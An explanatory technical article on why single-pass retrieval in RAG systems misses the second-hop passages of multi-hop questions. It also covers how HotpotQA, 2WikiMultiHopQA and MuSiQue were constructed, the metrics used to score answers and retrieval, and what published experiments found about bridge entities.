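# Why retrieval-augmented systems miss bridge entities in multi-hop questions, and how iterative retrieval finds them

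## What does a multi-hop question ask of a retrieval system?

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on facts from more than one document. To answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a person first has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. The example comes from *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a benchmark of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Many question-answering systems now search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. For a multi-hop question, that search has to find every document the answer depends on.

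### Answering from retrieved passages

A language model learns many facts in training and can try to answer from those alone. One HotpotQA question asks which government post "the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell" later held. A model in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tried to answer it without any documents. It correctly identified the woman as Shirley Temple but gave her post as Chief of Staff, when she was Chief of Protocol of the United States.

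A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches passages from a corpus, or collection of text, and adds them to the input a language model uses to answer the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the name. Its system combined the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an external memory that the model could search, and wrote more specific and factual text than a strong model without the memory.

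Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the corpus into passages, often a paragraph each, and builds an index, a data structure that makes them quick to search. For HotpotQA, *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) indexed the introductions of 5,233,329 Wikipedia articles. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a query, which in the simplest design is the question word for word. It scores the passages against the query and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. The reader, the model that produces the answer, receives the question and those k passages.

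Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, write retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a = LLM(Q, R(Q, C)). The retriever R selects passages from the corpus C for the question Q, and the language model produces the answer a from the question and those passages. In their experiments, plain RAG retrieved the top five passages (k = 5), about 870 words per question, so the language model never saw a passage ranked sixth or lower.

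### Scoring a passage against a query

Two ways of computing the score are common. BM25 matches words. It ignores word order and adds up a contribution from each query word t that occurs in the passage p:

s(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, p) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, p) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |p| / L)]

Here f(t, p) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |p| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length in the corpus. The constant k₁ (unrelated to the k in "top k") is usually about 1.2 to 2, and b is usually about 0.75. They limit how much repetition and passage length affect the score. With k₁ at 1.2, three occurrences in a passage of average length count about 1.6 times as much as one. IDF(t) measures how rare the word is and equals ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)], where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In an index the size of the Wikipedia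 one above, a word found in 50 passages gets a weight of about 11.5, and a word found in a million gets about 1.7. An unusual name therefore counts for far more than a common word like "film" or "woman".

Embedding similarity is meant to compare texts by meaning. A neural network trained to give related texts similar vectors converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model Dury (2026) used for HotpotQA in *Association ≠ Similarity* produces 1,024 numbers per text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the passage's, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If every vector has length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, so a computer can quickly compare one query with many passages. An embedding can connect "portrayed" in a question with "starring" in a passage, whereas BM25 treats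 them as unrelated strings.

With either score, single-pass retrieval is the same operation:

R_k(q, C) = the k passages p in C with the highest s(q, p)

The system searches once, using the original question as the query q. Both q and k are fixed before it retrieves any text from the corpus.

### Hops, bridge entities and evidence chains

A hop has no universal unit. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, note that some datasets count a step between documents and others a step between sections of one long document. Their formal definition of multi-hop question answering requires at least two pieces of context that together entail the answer, ordered so that each leads to the next. If the unit is a passage, a hop is one step towards the answer that needs a fact from another passage.

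The Kiss and Tell question takes two hops. Wikipedia's passage on the 1945 film says that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer. This is the first-hop passage, because it is about something the question mentions and it identifies the woman. (Some papers call it the "bridge paragraph".) Temple is the bridge entity, the intermediate person, place or thing that links two facts and that the question does not name. The passage about Temple is the second-hop passage. It lists her posts as ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia and as Chief of Protocol, which is the expected answer in HotpotQA. The evidence chain is the two passages in the order a system can find them.

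Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, split the same question into two sub-questions, one for each hop. The first asks who played Corliss Archer in the film, and the second asks what government position Shirley Temple held. Nobody can put Temple's name in the second sub-question before answering the first. Qi and colleagues show the same dependence in search queries. They worked backwards from the correct passages to derive an ideal query for each hop, first "Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell" and then "Shirley Temple". The question contains the first query word for word but no part of the second.

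Datasets label the passages needed to answer a question as gold passages. Distractors are passages that resemble the question but aren't needed to answer it. In one version of HotpotQA, each question comes with its two gold passages and eight distractors, and *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) prints all ten for a question about the film *Kiss and Tell*. The distractors include passages on the radio and television series *Meet Corliss Archer*, the British office of Lord High Treasurer and the village accountants of India. The most misleading is about the film's sequel, *A Kiss for Corliss*, which also stars Temple. A summarisation model in that paper, meant to select the sentences relevant to the question, chose the opening sentence about Temple and one about the sequel. It did not select the sentence about *Kiss and Tell* itself or the one containing the answer.

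Some chains are longer. Kang and Li discuss a three-hop question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed. The first bridge entity is Kevin Drew, who performed the album, and the second is Toronto, where his band, Broken Social Scene, formed. The buses there leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal.

### Bridge, comparison and intersection questions

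A **bridge question**, such as the one about Kiss and Tell, depends on an entity it doesn't mention, and the system must identify that entity before it can look up the answer. Some other questions also need two passages but have no such chain.

A **comparison question** names two entities and asks about a property they share. To answer "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?", a system needs one passage about each film-maker. Both were American, so the answer is yes. Neither passage is needed to find the other, so the system can look for them in either order or at the same time.

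An **intersection question** gives two descriptions of one unnamed entity, as in "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One passage lists Dave Parker among several former Pirates, and the passage about Parker gives his nickname. The answer must fit both descriptions, and a search could start from either.

Yang and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions by hand. They found 42 that require identifying a bridge entity before taking the second step, 27 comparisons and 15 intersections. Another 6 require inferring a property of something through a bridge entity (for example, a military unit's city from the air station where it is based), and 2 need more than two supporting facts. The remaining 8 were answerable from a single passage or not answerable at all. HotpotQA has only two labels, bridge and comparison, and intersection questions are labeled "bridge".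 A published score for its bridge questions therefore averages results on questions that require finding the bridge entity first and on some where the search can start from either of two conditions.

### Scoring the answer

Exact match (EM) scores an answer 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

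If the reference answer is "Chief of Protocol", the answer "Chief of Protocol of the United States" is correct but gets an exact match (EM) score of 0. Scoring drops the article "the", and three of the remaining six words match the reference, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The wrong answer "Chief of Staff" also gets an F1 of 0.67, because it shares two of its three words with the three-word reference. "Ambassador to Ghana", a government position Temple held, gets 0 on both EM and F1.

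Differences in answer style can affect exact match (EM) and F1 scores more than differences in knowledge. Kang and Li tested LightRAG, a system that retrieves through a graph of entities, and it answered in full sentences. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, it scored 0.000 on EM and 0.190 on F1, but a second language model, acting as judge, accepted 69.6% of its answers. Kang and Li therefore rely mainly on the judge.

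### Scoring the search

Answer scores mix the retriever's failures with the reader's, so researchers also score the ranking directly. AUC is the probability that a random gold passage scores higher than a random distractor; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The two gold passages and eight distractors for Kiss and Tell form 16 such pairs. A retriever that ranked the film's passage above all eight distractors and Temple's above only four would order 12 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. This is the average of 1.0 for the film's passage and 0.5 for Temple's. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured an AUC of 0.887 for embedding similarity on 500 HotpotQA questions. That is fairly high, but the average alone doesn't show whether both gold passages rank equally well.

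Recall@k is the share of gold passages found among the top k results. If the film's passage ranks 1st and Temple's 14th, recall@5 is 0.5 and recall@20 is 1. Recall also depends heavily on the size of the candidate pool. *AB-RAG* (2026) reports 100% recall at k = 10 when each question comes with only about ten candidates, because the system has retrieved the whole pool.

Full-chain coverage is stricter: the share of questions for which every gold passage reached the reader. The two measures can drift far apart. Here are four invented questions with two gold passages each:

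| Question | First-hop passage in top 5 | Second-hop passage in top 5 | Recall@5 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| B | yes | no | 0.5 | no |
| C | yes | no | 0.5 | no |
| D | yes | no | 0.5 | no |
| All four | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 | 25% |

The retriever found five of the eight gold passages, but the reader received all the evidence for only one question in four. If the retriever had also missed the second-hop passage for A, recall would have fallen only to 0.5, but coverage would have fallen to zero.

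In Dury's results, embedding similarity search over 66,581 passages had a recall@5 of 0.831 on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, but it found both gold passages for only 5,046 of them (68%). Because each question has two gold passages, the same recall could mean that the search found both for as few as 66% of questions, if every failure missed one passage, or as many as 83%, if every failure missed both. The measured 68% is near the bottom of that range because most failures missed only one passage. Recall on the 2,359 failed questions was 0.468, so roughly 2,200 had one gold passage in the top five and 150 had none.

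The gap widens as chains get longer. Kang and Li measured full-chain coverage on MuSiQue, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions. Plain RAG with five passages retrieved the whole chain for 46% of two-hop questions, 7% of three-hop and 1% of four-hop. Some decline is expected because longer chains require the system to find more passages. If it found each passage independently with probability 0.68, it would complete 46% of two-passage chains, 31% of three-passage chains and 21% of four-passage chains. The measured decline is much steeper, so either the passages in longer chains are harder to find or they displace one another from the top five.

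## How do HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA test multi-hop retrieval?

Each question in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA was built from a set of Wikipedia passages, usually two, and answering it requires all of them. Researchers therefore know which passages a search should find. Crowd workers wrote the HotpotQA questions, while a program generated the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions from a database of facts. Both benchmarks can test retrieval with ten candidate passages per question or with millions, which is harder.

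### Pairing passages for HotpotQA

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and found that most sets were unsuitable for writing a meaningful multi-hop question. So they chose pairs of paragraphs themselves, using Wikipedia's links. They extracted every hyperlink in the first paragraph of every article in a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017. The links form a directed graph, in which an edge (a, b) means that the first paragraph of article a links to article b. In the Radiohead example, a is the band's article and b is the article on the bridge entity, Thom Yorke.

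Some Wikipedia articles make poor bridge entities. Many articles link to countries but have little else in common with them, and few crowd workers can write a good question about the IPv4 protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore chose bridge entities only from a hand-picked set of articles. They curated 591 categories from Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, tried out sample pairs of linked articles from each, and selected the categories in which a multi-hop question was usually possible. The collection program picked a bridge article at random from the approved set, then one of the links pointing to it. As a result, the bridge entities tend to be well known, and a language model may already know the facts about them.

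The program drew a linked pair with probability 0.75. Otherwise it drew a comparison pair, two entries from one of 42 hand-made lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth. Workers had to write some comparison questions with yes-or-no answers, because other wordings can make one of the passages unnecessary. For example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

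Workers could write any question that needed both passages, so b was not always the entity missing from the question. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. Its gold passages are about Mother Love Bone and about *Return to Olympus*, an album by the band Malfunkshun. The album's passage mentions Mother Love Bone, but the band's passage doesn't mention the album, so the album is a and Mother Love Bone is b. The question names Mother Love Bone and leaves out the singer Andrew Wood, who appears in both passages but is the main subject of neither. A search has to start at b, find Wood's name there and use it to reach a.

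The "bridge" label in HotpotQA therefore records how the program paired the passages. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) makes the same distinction and re-sorts the questions by the reasoning they require. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from the dev and test sets by hand, and only about two-thirds of the non-comparison questions depended on a bridge entity. A second sample of 100, from the training data, had almost twice as many intersections (29% against 15%) and fewer chains through a bridge entity (38% against 42%). With samples this small, the 42% could be about ten points off in either direction.

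### Supporting facts

After writing a question, the worker marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determine the answer. The Mother Love Bone question has five, two in the album's passage and three in the band's. A system can earn a score for picking out the same sentences, and a joint score that combines this with the score for its answer. Joint precision is the answer's precision multiplied by the sentences' precision, and joint recall is calculated the same way. A perfect answer with a precision and recall of 0.5 on the sentences gets a joint F1 of 0.5.

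A model can get a good score with a useless explanation. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) describes a model that answered correctly and scored 0.5 on supporting facts, even though the facts it selected left out the sentence containing its answer.

HotpotQA does not include intermediate answers or sub-questions, so a researcher measuring how often a system finds the second-hop passage must first work out which of the two gold passages comes second.

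### Which questions reached the test sets

Yang and colleagues set aside questions that seemed too easy. They read between three and ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who together wrote more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one passage, they put all of that worker's questions into a training set called *train-easy*. Then they trained a question-answering model on part of the remaining data and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts. The 60% of questions that the model answered correctly and with high confidence became *train-medium*, and the dev and test sets contain only questions from the other 40%.

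| HotpotQA split | Questions | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| train-easy | 18,089 | mostly single-hop |
| train-medium | 56,814 | multi-hop, within reach of the 2018 model |
| train-hard | 15,661 | hard multi-hop |
| dev | 7,405 | hard multi-hop |
| test, distractor setting | 7,405 | hard multi-hop |
| test, full-wiki setting | 7,405 | hard multi-hop |
| Total | 112,779 | |

"Hard" here means hard to read, and the filter made little difference to how hard the passages are to find. When Yang and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for samples of 1,000 questions, the gold passages had an average rank of 288 for train-medium, 304 for dev and 286 for test.

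### Ten passages or five million

In the **distractor setting**, the system receives ten passages with each question, two gold and eight distractors, in random order. Yang and colleagues found the distractors by searching Wikipedia with the question as the query and ranking the results by tf-idf, a word-matching score that, like BM25, gives rare terms more weight. The gold passages are always included, whether or not a search would find them, so a system only has to recognize the second-hop passage among ten candidates. Even guessing does fairly well, since five passages drawn at random from the ten include half of the gold passages on average, and both for 22% of questions.

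In the **full-wiki setting**, the system receives only the question and must search the introductions of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million passages. According to HotpotQA's website, each is the first paragraph of an article with more than 50 characters, not counting link markup. With so many passages, a guess has practically no chance, and the reader model receives the second-hop passage only if the retriever finds it. Full wiki is therefore the only one of the two settings that tests open retrieval.

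Yang and colleagues tested the same baseline model in both HotpotQA settings, with ten passages per question. Its answer F1 on the dev questions fell from 58.3 with the ten supplied passages (the distractor setting) to 34.4 with the top ten from a tf-idf search of Wikipedia (the full-wiki setting). The two settings have separate test sets because otherwise anyone could look up the gold passages for a full-wiki question in its distractor version.

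A system tested in the full-wiki setting doesn't always search all of Wikipedia. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) uses full-wiki questions, but each comes with only 80 to 120 candidate passages, taken from the output of an earlier multi-hop retriever. The candidates include both gold passages, so the experiment tests how well a method chooses among passages after another system has already found the bridge entity's passage.

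### Generating a 2WikiMultiHopQA question

2WikiMultiHopQA takes its facts from Wikidata, a database that stores statements as triples of subject, relation and object. Its passages are the summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes how a program combined the two into 192,606 questions. One of its examples starts from the film *La La Land*:

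1. The program picks the film and reads its statements in Wikidata. One is (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment).
2. It moves to the object of that triple and reads the statements about Summit Entertainment. One is (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger).
3. It fetches the Wikipedia passages about the film and the company and checks that they satisfy four conditions.
4. It fills in a handwritten template for this pair of relations: "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" The answer is Bernd Eichinger.

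The bridge entity is Summit Entertainment. The four conditions in step 3 are meant to ensure that the question really takes two hops:

- The film's passage mentions Summit Entertainment, so a reader can discover the bridge entity there.
- The company's passage mentions Eichinger, so it contains the answer.
- The film's passage does not mention Eichinger. Otherwise one passage would be enough.
- The company's passage does not mention *La La Land*.

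The last condition makes the second-hop passage hard to find with the original question. The film's title is the most distinctive part of the question, but the program excludes passages that contain it. A word-matching search can therefore match only ordinary words such as "founder" and "company". HotpotQA has no such rule. Thom Yorke's article mentions Radiohead, so a search for the band's name can find it directly.

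The program checks whether a name appears in a passage, but not whether the passage states the relation. Someone listed in Wikidata as a person's mother might appear in the article in another role, and then the gold passage doesn't support the answer. This may be one reason people do worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA. Taking the best of three people's answers to each of 100 questions gave an F1 of 91.8, while a similar upper bound on HotpotQA was 98.8.

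### Four question types

The *La La Land* question is compositional, the most common of four types in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Type | Questions | Share | Gold passages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 57,989 | 30% | 2 | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? |
| Inference | 7,478 | 4% | 2 | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? |
| Compositional | 86,979 | 45% | 2 | Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film? |
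| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | 21% | 4 | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? |

Inference questions also join two triples, but replace the two relations with one. Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and Wikidata listed her father as James Hanks, so he is the answer to the question about Lincoln's maternal grandfather. The program relies on 28 such logical rules, including one that the mother of a person's spouse is that person's mother-in-law. Candidate rules came from AMIE, a program that finds regularities in databases, and were checked by hand. The question about Lincoln's grandfather doesn't mention his mother, so a system has to infer that it should look for her, whereas a compositional question describes the missing entity ("the company that distributed…").

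Bridge-comparison questions leave out the names of two entities needed to answer them. To compare the directors of *La La Land* and *Tenet*, a system needs the passages about both films and then those about both directors. If the reader receives five passages, it needs four of them to be these, so only one can be irrelevant.

The comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA come from templates derived from 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training data. The bridge-comparison templates were made by extending these by hand.

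### Evidence triples, distractors and splits

Each 2WikiMultiHopQA question comes with supporting sentences and evidence triples, which name the bridge entity and the relation at each hop. HotpotQA doesn't include these triples. A system can also be asked to produce them. The baseline model got the full set exactly right for about 1% of test questions, while people averaged 58% on a sample of 100. The 2WikiMultiHopQA paper suggests that the human score was not higher partly because Wikidata can list several names for the same person and the scoring accepts only one.

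The questions are also regular, as the triples show. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found only 35 different relations in them. The paper's system split each question into sub-questions. One version chose the relations from a list of these 35 and scored an F1 of 70.3 on the evidence triples in the dev set. A second version copied the wording of each relation from the question and scored only 25.7, although its answers were almost as good (an F1 of 73.8 against 74.5). Much of the gap in evidence scores therefore seems to come from having Wikidata's labels. A system that works from a fixed list of relations could do poorly on questions from real users.

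Each 2WikiMultiHopQA question comes with ten passages, as in HotpotQA. Eight of them are distractors, or six for a bridge-comparison question. The distractors were chosen from the 50 Wikipedia passages most similar to the question by tf-idf, using the entity types of the gold passages. The distractors for a question about a film and a company should therefore include other films and companies.

2WikiMultiHopQA is split according to whether a model designed for single-hop questions could solve each question. The model solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, about 80%, which suggests that many of them allow shortcuts. Those questions went into the training data. The remaining 37,728 make up a hard training set, a dev set and a test set, with 12,576 questions in each.

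### MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* has longer chains. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built its 24,814 questions by joining single-hop questions from five existing datasets. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" To filter out shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues removed the linking name from the second question and rejected the pair if a model could still find the answer. Crowd workers then rewrote the chains as natural questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. Each question comes with 20 passages, its sub-questions and their answers, so researchers can measure retrieval at every hop.

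### Pooling passages into a small corpus

2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue supply passages for each question but no corpus to search. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) created a search corpus for each dataset by merging the passages from all its training, dev and test questions. For HotpotQA, it kept the full Wikipedia corpus.

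*HippoRAG* (2024) adopted the idea on a much smaller scale. To limit costs, it took 1,000 questions from the validation set of each benchmark and merged only the passages supplied with them into one pool per benchmark. The pools contained 9,221 passages for HotpotQA, 6,119 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue. A system searches the whole pool for every question, so one question's passages act as distractors for the others. Many later experiments use the same setup, with 500 or 1,000 questions.

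HotpotQA results can therefore come from corpora of very different sizes:

| What the system searches | Passages |
|---|---|
| Distractor setting | 10 per question |
| Candidates in *Finding the Right Balance* | 80–120 per question |
| Pool from 1,000 questions | 9,221 or 9,811 |
| Dury's corpus for 7,405 questions | 66,581 |
| Full wiki | 5,233,329 |

A pooled corpus is a harder test than ten supplied passages, because the system must search for the second-hop passage among thousands. But the pool always contains that passage, and most of the others were chosen for unrelated questions. The smaller HotpotQA pool also has only about 1/570 as many passages as the full-wiki corpus, so far fewer could outrank the right one.

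Cost is the main reason for pooling. Some retrieval methods use a language model to extract entities and relations from every passage before anyone asks a question. In *Clue-RAG* (2025), this produced about 210,000 entities from the 9,221 HotpotQA passages. Extraction has since become cheap, however. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) pooled the passages of 500 questions per benchmark and built each index for about $1 with a small open-weight model. The HotpotQA pool can't have held more than 5,000 passages, so at the same price per passage the full-wiki corpus would cost at least $1,000, which many research groups could afford.

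Even pools built from the same number of questions can differ in size. For 1,000 HotpotQA questions, *HippoRAG* and *Clue-RAG* report 9,221 passages, while *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) and *ConRAG* (2026) report 9,811. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the usual figure is 6,119, but *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) searched 6,343. These differences are small compared with the gap between a pool and all of Wikipedia, but recall@5 scores that two papers report on "1,000 HotpotQA questions" may still come from different tests.

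## Why does a single search miss the bridge entity's passage?

Single-pass retrieval scores each passage only on what it shares with the original question. A bridge question does not name the subject of its second-hop passage, so the words that best identify that passage, usually those in its title, do not raise its score. The passage is ranked on whatever else it shares with the question, and passages that contain names from the question can rank above it.

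The system also scores each passage separately. A person who reads the passage about the film *Kiss and Tell* knows to look for Shirley Temple next, but retrieving that passage doesn't change the score s(q, p) of Temple's passage, because the query q is still the original question.

### Counting the shared words

Search engines often ignore very common words such as "the" and "and". Without them, the Kiss and Tell question has ten words: government, position, held, woman, portrayed, Corliss, Archer, film, Kiss, Tell. The table compares these words with five of the passages HotpotQA supplies with the question. The scores are illustrative.

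| Passage | Words shared with the question | Count | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiss and Tell*, the film (first hop) | Corliss, Archer, film, Kiss, Tell | 5 | 32.7 |
| *A Kiss for Corliss*, its sequel | Corliss, film, Kiss, Tell | 4 | 25.7 |
| *Meet Corliss Archer*, the radio series | Corliss, Archer | 2 | 17.1 |
| Village accountants of India | government, position | 2 | 6.8 |
| Shirley Temple (second hop) | none | 0 | 0 |

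These scores are based on an assumed index of 5,233,329 passages in which "Corliss" occurs in 200, "Archer" and "Kiss" in 5,000 each, "Tell" in 10,000, "position" in 100,000, "government" in 300,000 and "film" in 500,000. Every passage is also assumed to be of average length and to contain each shared word once, so its BM25 score is the sum of those words' IDF weights. Different counts would change the other scores, but the score of zero would stay the same.

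Temple's passage calls her an actress and a diplomat and lists three government posts, but it uses none of the ten words. Its closest word is "businesswoman", which BM25 treats as unrelated to "woman". Even the passage about village accountants scores higher, because it describes the job as a government position.

With k = 3, the reader would get the film, its sequel and the radio series. With k = 5, it would probably also get the television series and the Broadway play on which the film was based. Even a much larger k would miss Temple's passage, because under the assumed counts at least 500,000 passages share a word with the question and so outrank hers. Many search engines return only passages with at least one matching word, so they would never return it. If the query were "Shirley Temple", both words would match the passage's title, and the same formula would rank her passage at or near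 the top.

Bacellar (2026) argues in *BridgeRAG* that a passage's score for the second hop should depend on the passage already found, not just on the question. In one example, the question is who the spouse is of the actor who played the Terminator. A passage about the film matches the question well, but the right passage is about Maria Shriver, and its relevance is clear only once you know that Arnold Schwarzenegger played the part.

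Bacellar's own experiment modestly supports this argument. A language model ranked the same candidate passages with and without seeing the first-hop passage. Seeing it raised recall@5 from 0.944 to 0.953 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 0.809 to 0.815 on MuSiQue, though the MuSiQue gain could be chance. But earlier searches had already used the first-hop passage to collect the candidates, so most of the benefit may have come before the ranking. A large language model may also know who played the Terminator without seeing the first-hop passage.

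### What embeddings change

An embedding model can match the question to Temple's passage even if they share no words. The question describes a woman who acted in a film and held a government post, and the passage is about an actress who became an ambassador. But other people fit that description too. Unless the model learned in training that Temple played Corliss Archer, nothing in the question's vector singles her out, and her passage's rank depends on how many others fit equally well.

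*IndexRAG* (Bao and Shi, 2026) gives an example of this problem. The question was where the director of the film *Aylwin* was born, and the system searched 6,262 passages with an OpenAI embedding model. The top result was the passage about *Aylwin*, which names Henry Edwards as the director. The next two were about Jim Wynorski and Frank Launder, filmmakers with no connection to *Aylwin*, and both passages give dates of birth. The reader model did not receive the passage with Edwards's birthplace, and it answered "Henry Edwards".

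The missing passage is often not far down the list. Dury inspected 50 HotpotQA questions for which a reranking method had brought a missing gold passage into the top five. Typically, the original search had ranked the first-hop passage high and the second-hop passage between 6th and 90th. For example, the passage about Ron Dermer was 49th, and the one about the 1964 New York Jets season was 90th. The method reordered only the top 100, so the sample could not include passages that ranked lower. Across all 7,405 questions, taking 20 passages instead of five raised recall from 0.831 to 0.913.

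Combining word matching with embeddings does not remove the problem, since both methods compare passages with the same question. *StratRAG* (2026) tested this combination on 171 bridge questions. The first gold passage was usually at the top of the list, but recall@2 was only 0.67.

### Which gold passage ranks lower

Kumar's August 2026 paper is mainly about filtering passages after retrieval, but it also reports how well embeddings rank each kind of gold passage. Kumar sampled 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and used a small embedding model, bge-small-en-v1.5, to score every passage supplied with them.

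Kumar then divided the gold passages by whether they contained the answer text. In a bridge question, the passage with the answer is usually the second-hop passage, and the one without it is the first-hop passage. The table gives the AUC for each group.

| Question type | Questions | Gold passage without the answer | Gold passage with the answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA bridge | 543 | 0.927 | 0.796 | 0.131 |
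| HotpotQA comparison | 157 | 0.969 | 0.972 | −0.003 |
| 2Wiki compositional | 189 | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.271 |
| 2Wiki inference | 54 | 0.972 | 0.683 | 0.289 |
| 2Wiki comparison | 138 | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.002 |

The comparison questions serve as a control. The embedding model and scoring method are the same, but these questions name the subjects of both gold passages, and the gap disappears. This is strong evidence that the missing name causes the gap. If passages containing answers were harder to match, they would score lower on comparison questions too.

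If the AUC values held within every question, an average of 0.6 of the eight distractors supplied with a HotpotQA bridge question would outrank the first-hop passage, and 1.6 would outrank the second-hop passage. For a compositional question, the averages would be 0.2 and 2.3. In a larger corpus, the same AUC would put many more distractors above the gold passage. Among 9,811 passages, even an AUC of 0.999 would put about ten above it, enough to keep it out of the top five. Kumar scored only the supplied passages, so the experiment does not measure how often a search of a whole corpus would fail.

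The paper describes 500 questions per benchmark, but the HotpotQA rows total 700, so the rows by type must come from a larger sample. The conclusion does not depend on the extra questions, since the paper's overall result for 500 HotpotQA questions has a gap in the same direction (0.941 against 0.849). The 2WikiMultiHopQA rows total 381, and the other 119 questions are presumably of the fourth type, bridge-comparison, which the table omits.

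Those missing questions probably explain why the gap reverses over all 500 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, where gold passages with the answer have an AUC of 0.840 and those without it have 0.788. Bridge-comparison questions are a likelier cause than comparison questions, to which Kumar attributes the reversal, because the gap for comparison questions is only 0.002. When a bridge-comparison question asks which of two films has the older director, the answer is a film that the question names. The directors' passages are harder to find, and they usually don't contain the answer. A passage is therefore hard to find when the question does not name its subject, whether or not the passage contains the answer.

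Dividing passages by whether they contain the answer is also imperfect on HotpotQA. Of the 700 questions, 502 had exactly one gold passage containing the answer, and 58% of all gold passages contained it, so about 155 questions had the answer in both passages. For any bridge questions among them, the first-hop passage was grouped with the second-hop passage. This makes the two groups more alike, so the real gap between hops is probably wider than 0.131.

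Kumar repeated the test with three small embedding models on 200 HotpotQA questions and found gaps of 0.116 for bge-small-en-v1.5, 0.107 for e5-base-v2 and 0.150 for gte-base. In *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) ran a related test that included larger models, such as the seven-billion-parameter NV-Embed-v2. He searched for the second-hop passage using either the question or the text of the first-hop passage as the query. The question worked better on comparison questions, and the first-hop passage worked better on compositional and inference questions. The pattern was the same for every embedding model tested, so a larger model does not remove the disadvantage of a missing name.

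On MuSiQue, the AUC over all gold passages fell from 0.819 on 259 two-hop questions to 0.677 on 78 four-hop questions. Some decline is inevitable, because the easy first-hop passage is one of two gold passages in a two-hop question but one of four in a four-hop question. This effect seems too small to explain the whole drop. Even if the first-hop passage always ranked above every distractor, giving it an AUC of 1, the other passage in a two-hop question would need an AUC of 0.638 to produce the average of 0.819. A four-hop question with the same first passage and three others at 0.638 would average 0.729, well above 0.677. The passages in longer chains therefore seem harder to find individually, although the margins of error leave some doubt.

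### Searching all of Wikipedia

In 2019, Qi and colleagues tested single-pass retrieval in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting by using each dev set question as a BM25 query. The top ten results included the easier gold passage for 87.85% of questions and the harder one for 36.91%. When they excluded comparison questions, the harder passage appeared for 27.88%. Their search engine made two adjustments to favor passages whose titles matched the query, and without these it found the harder passage for only 29.55% of all questions.

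Much of the difference between 87.85% for the "first" passage and 36.91% for the "second" comes from how the passages were labeled rather than from a difference between hops. HotpotQA does not record which gold passage comes first, so Qi and colleagues labeled whichever was easier to retrieve as "first". The "first" passage is therefore in the top ten whenever at least one gold passage is, and the "second" is there only when both are.

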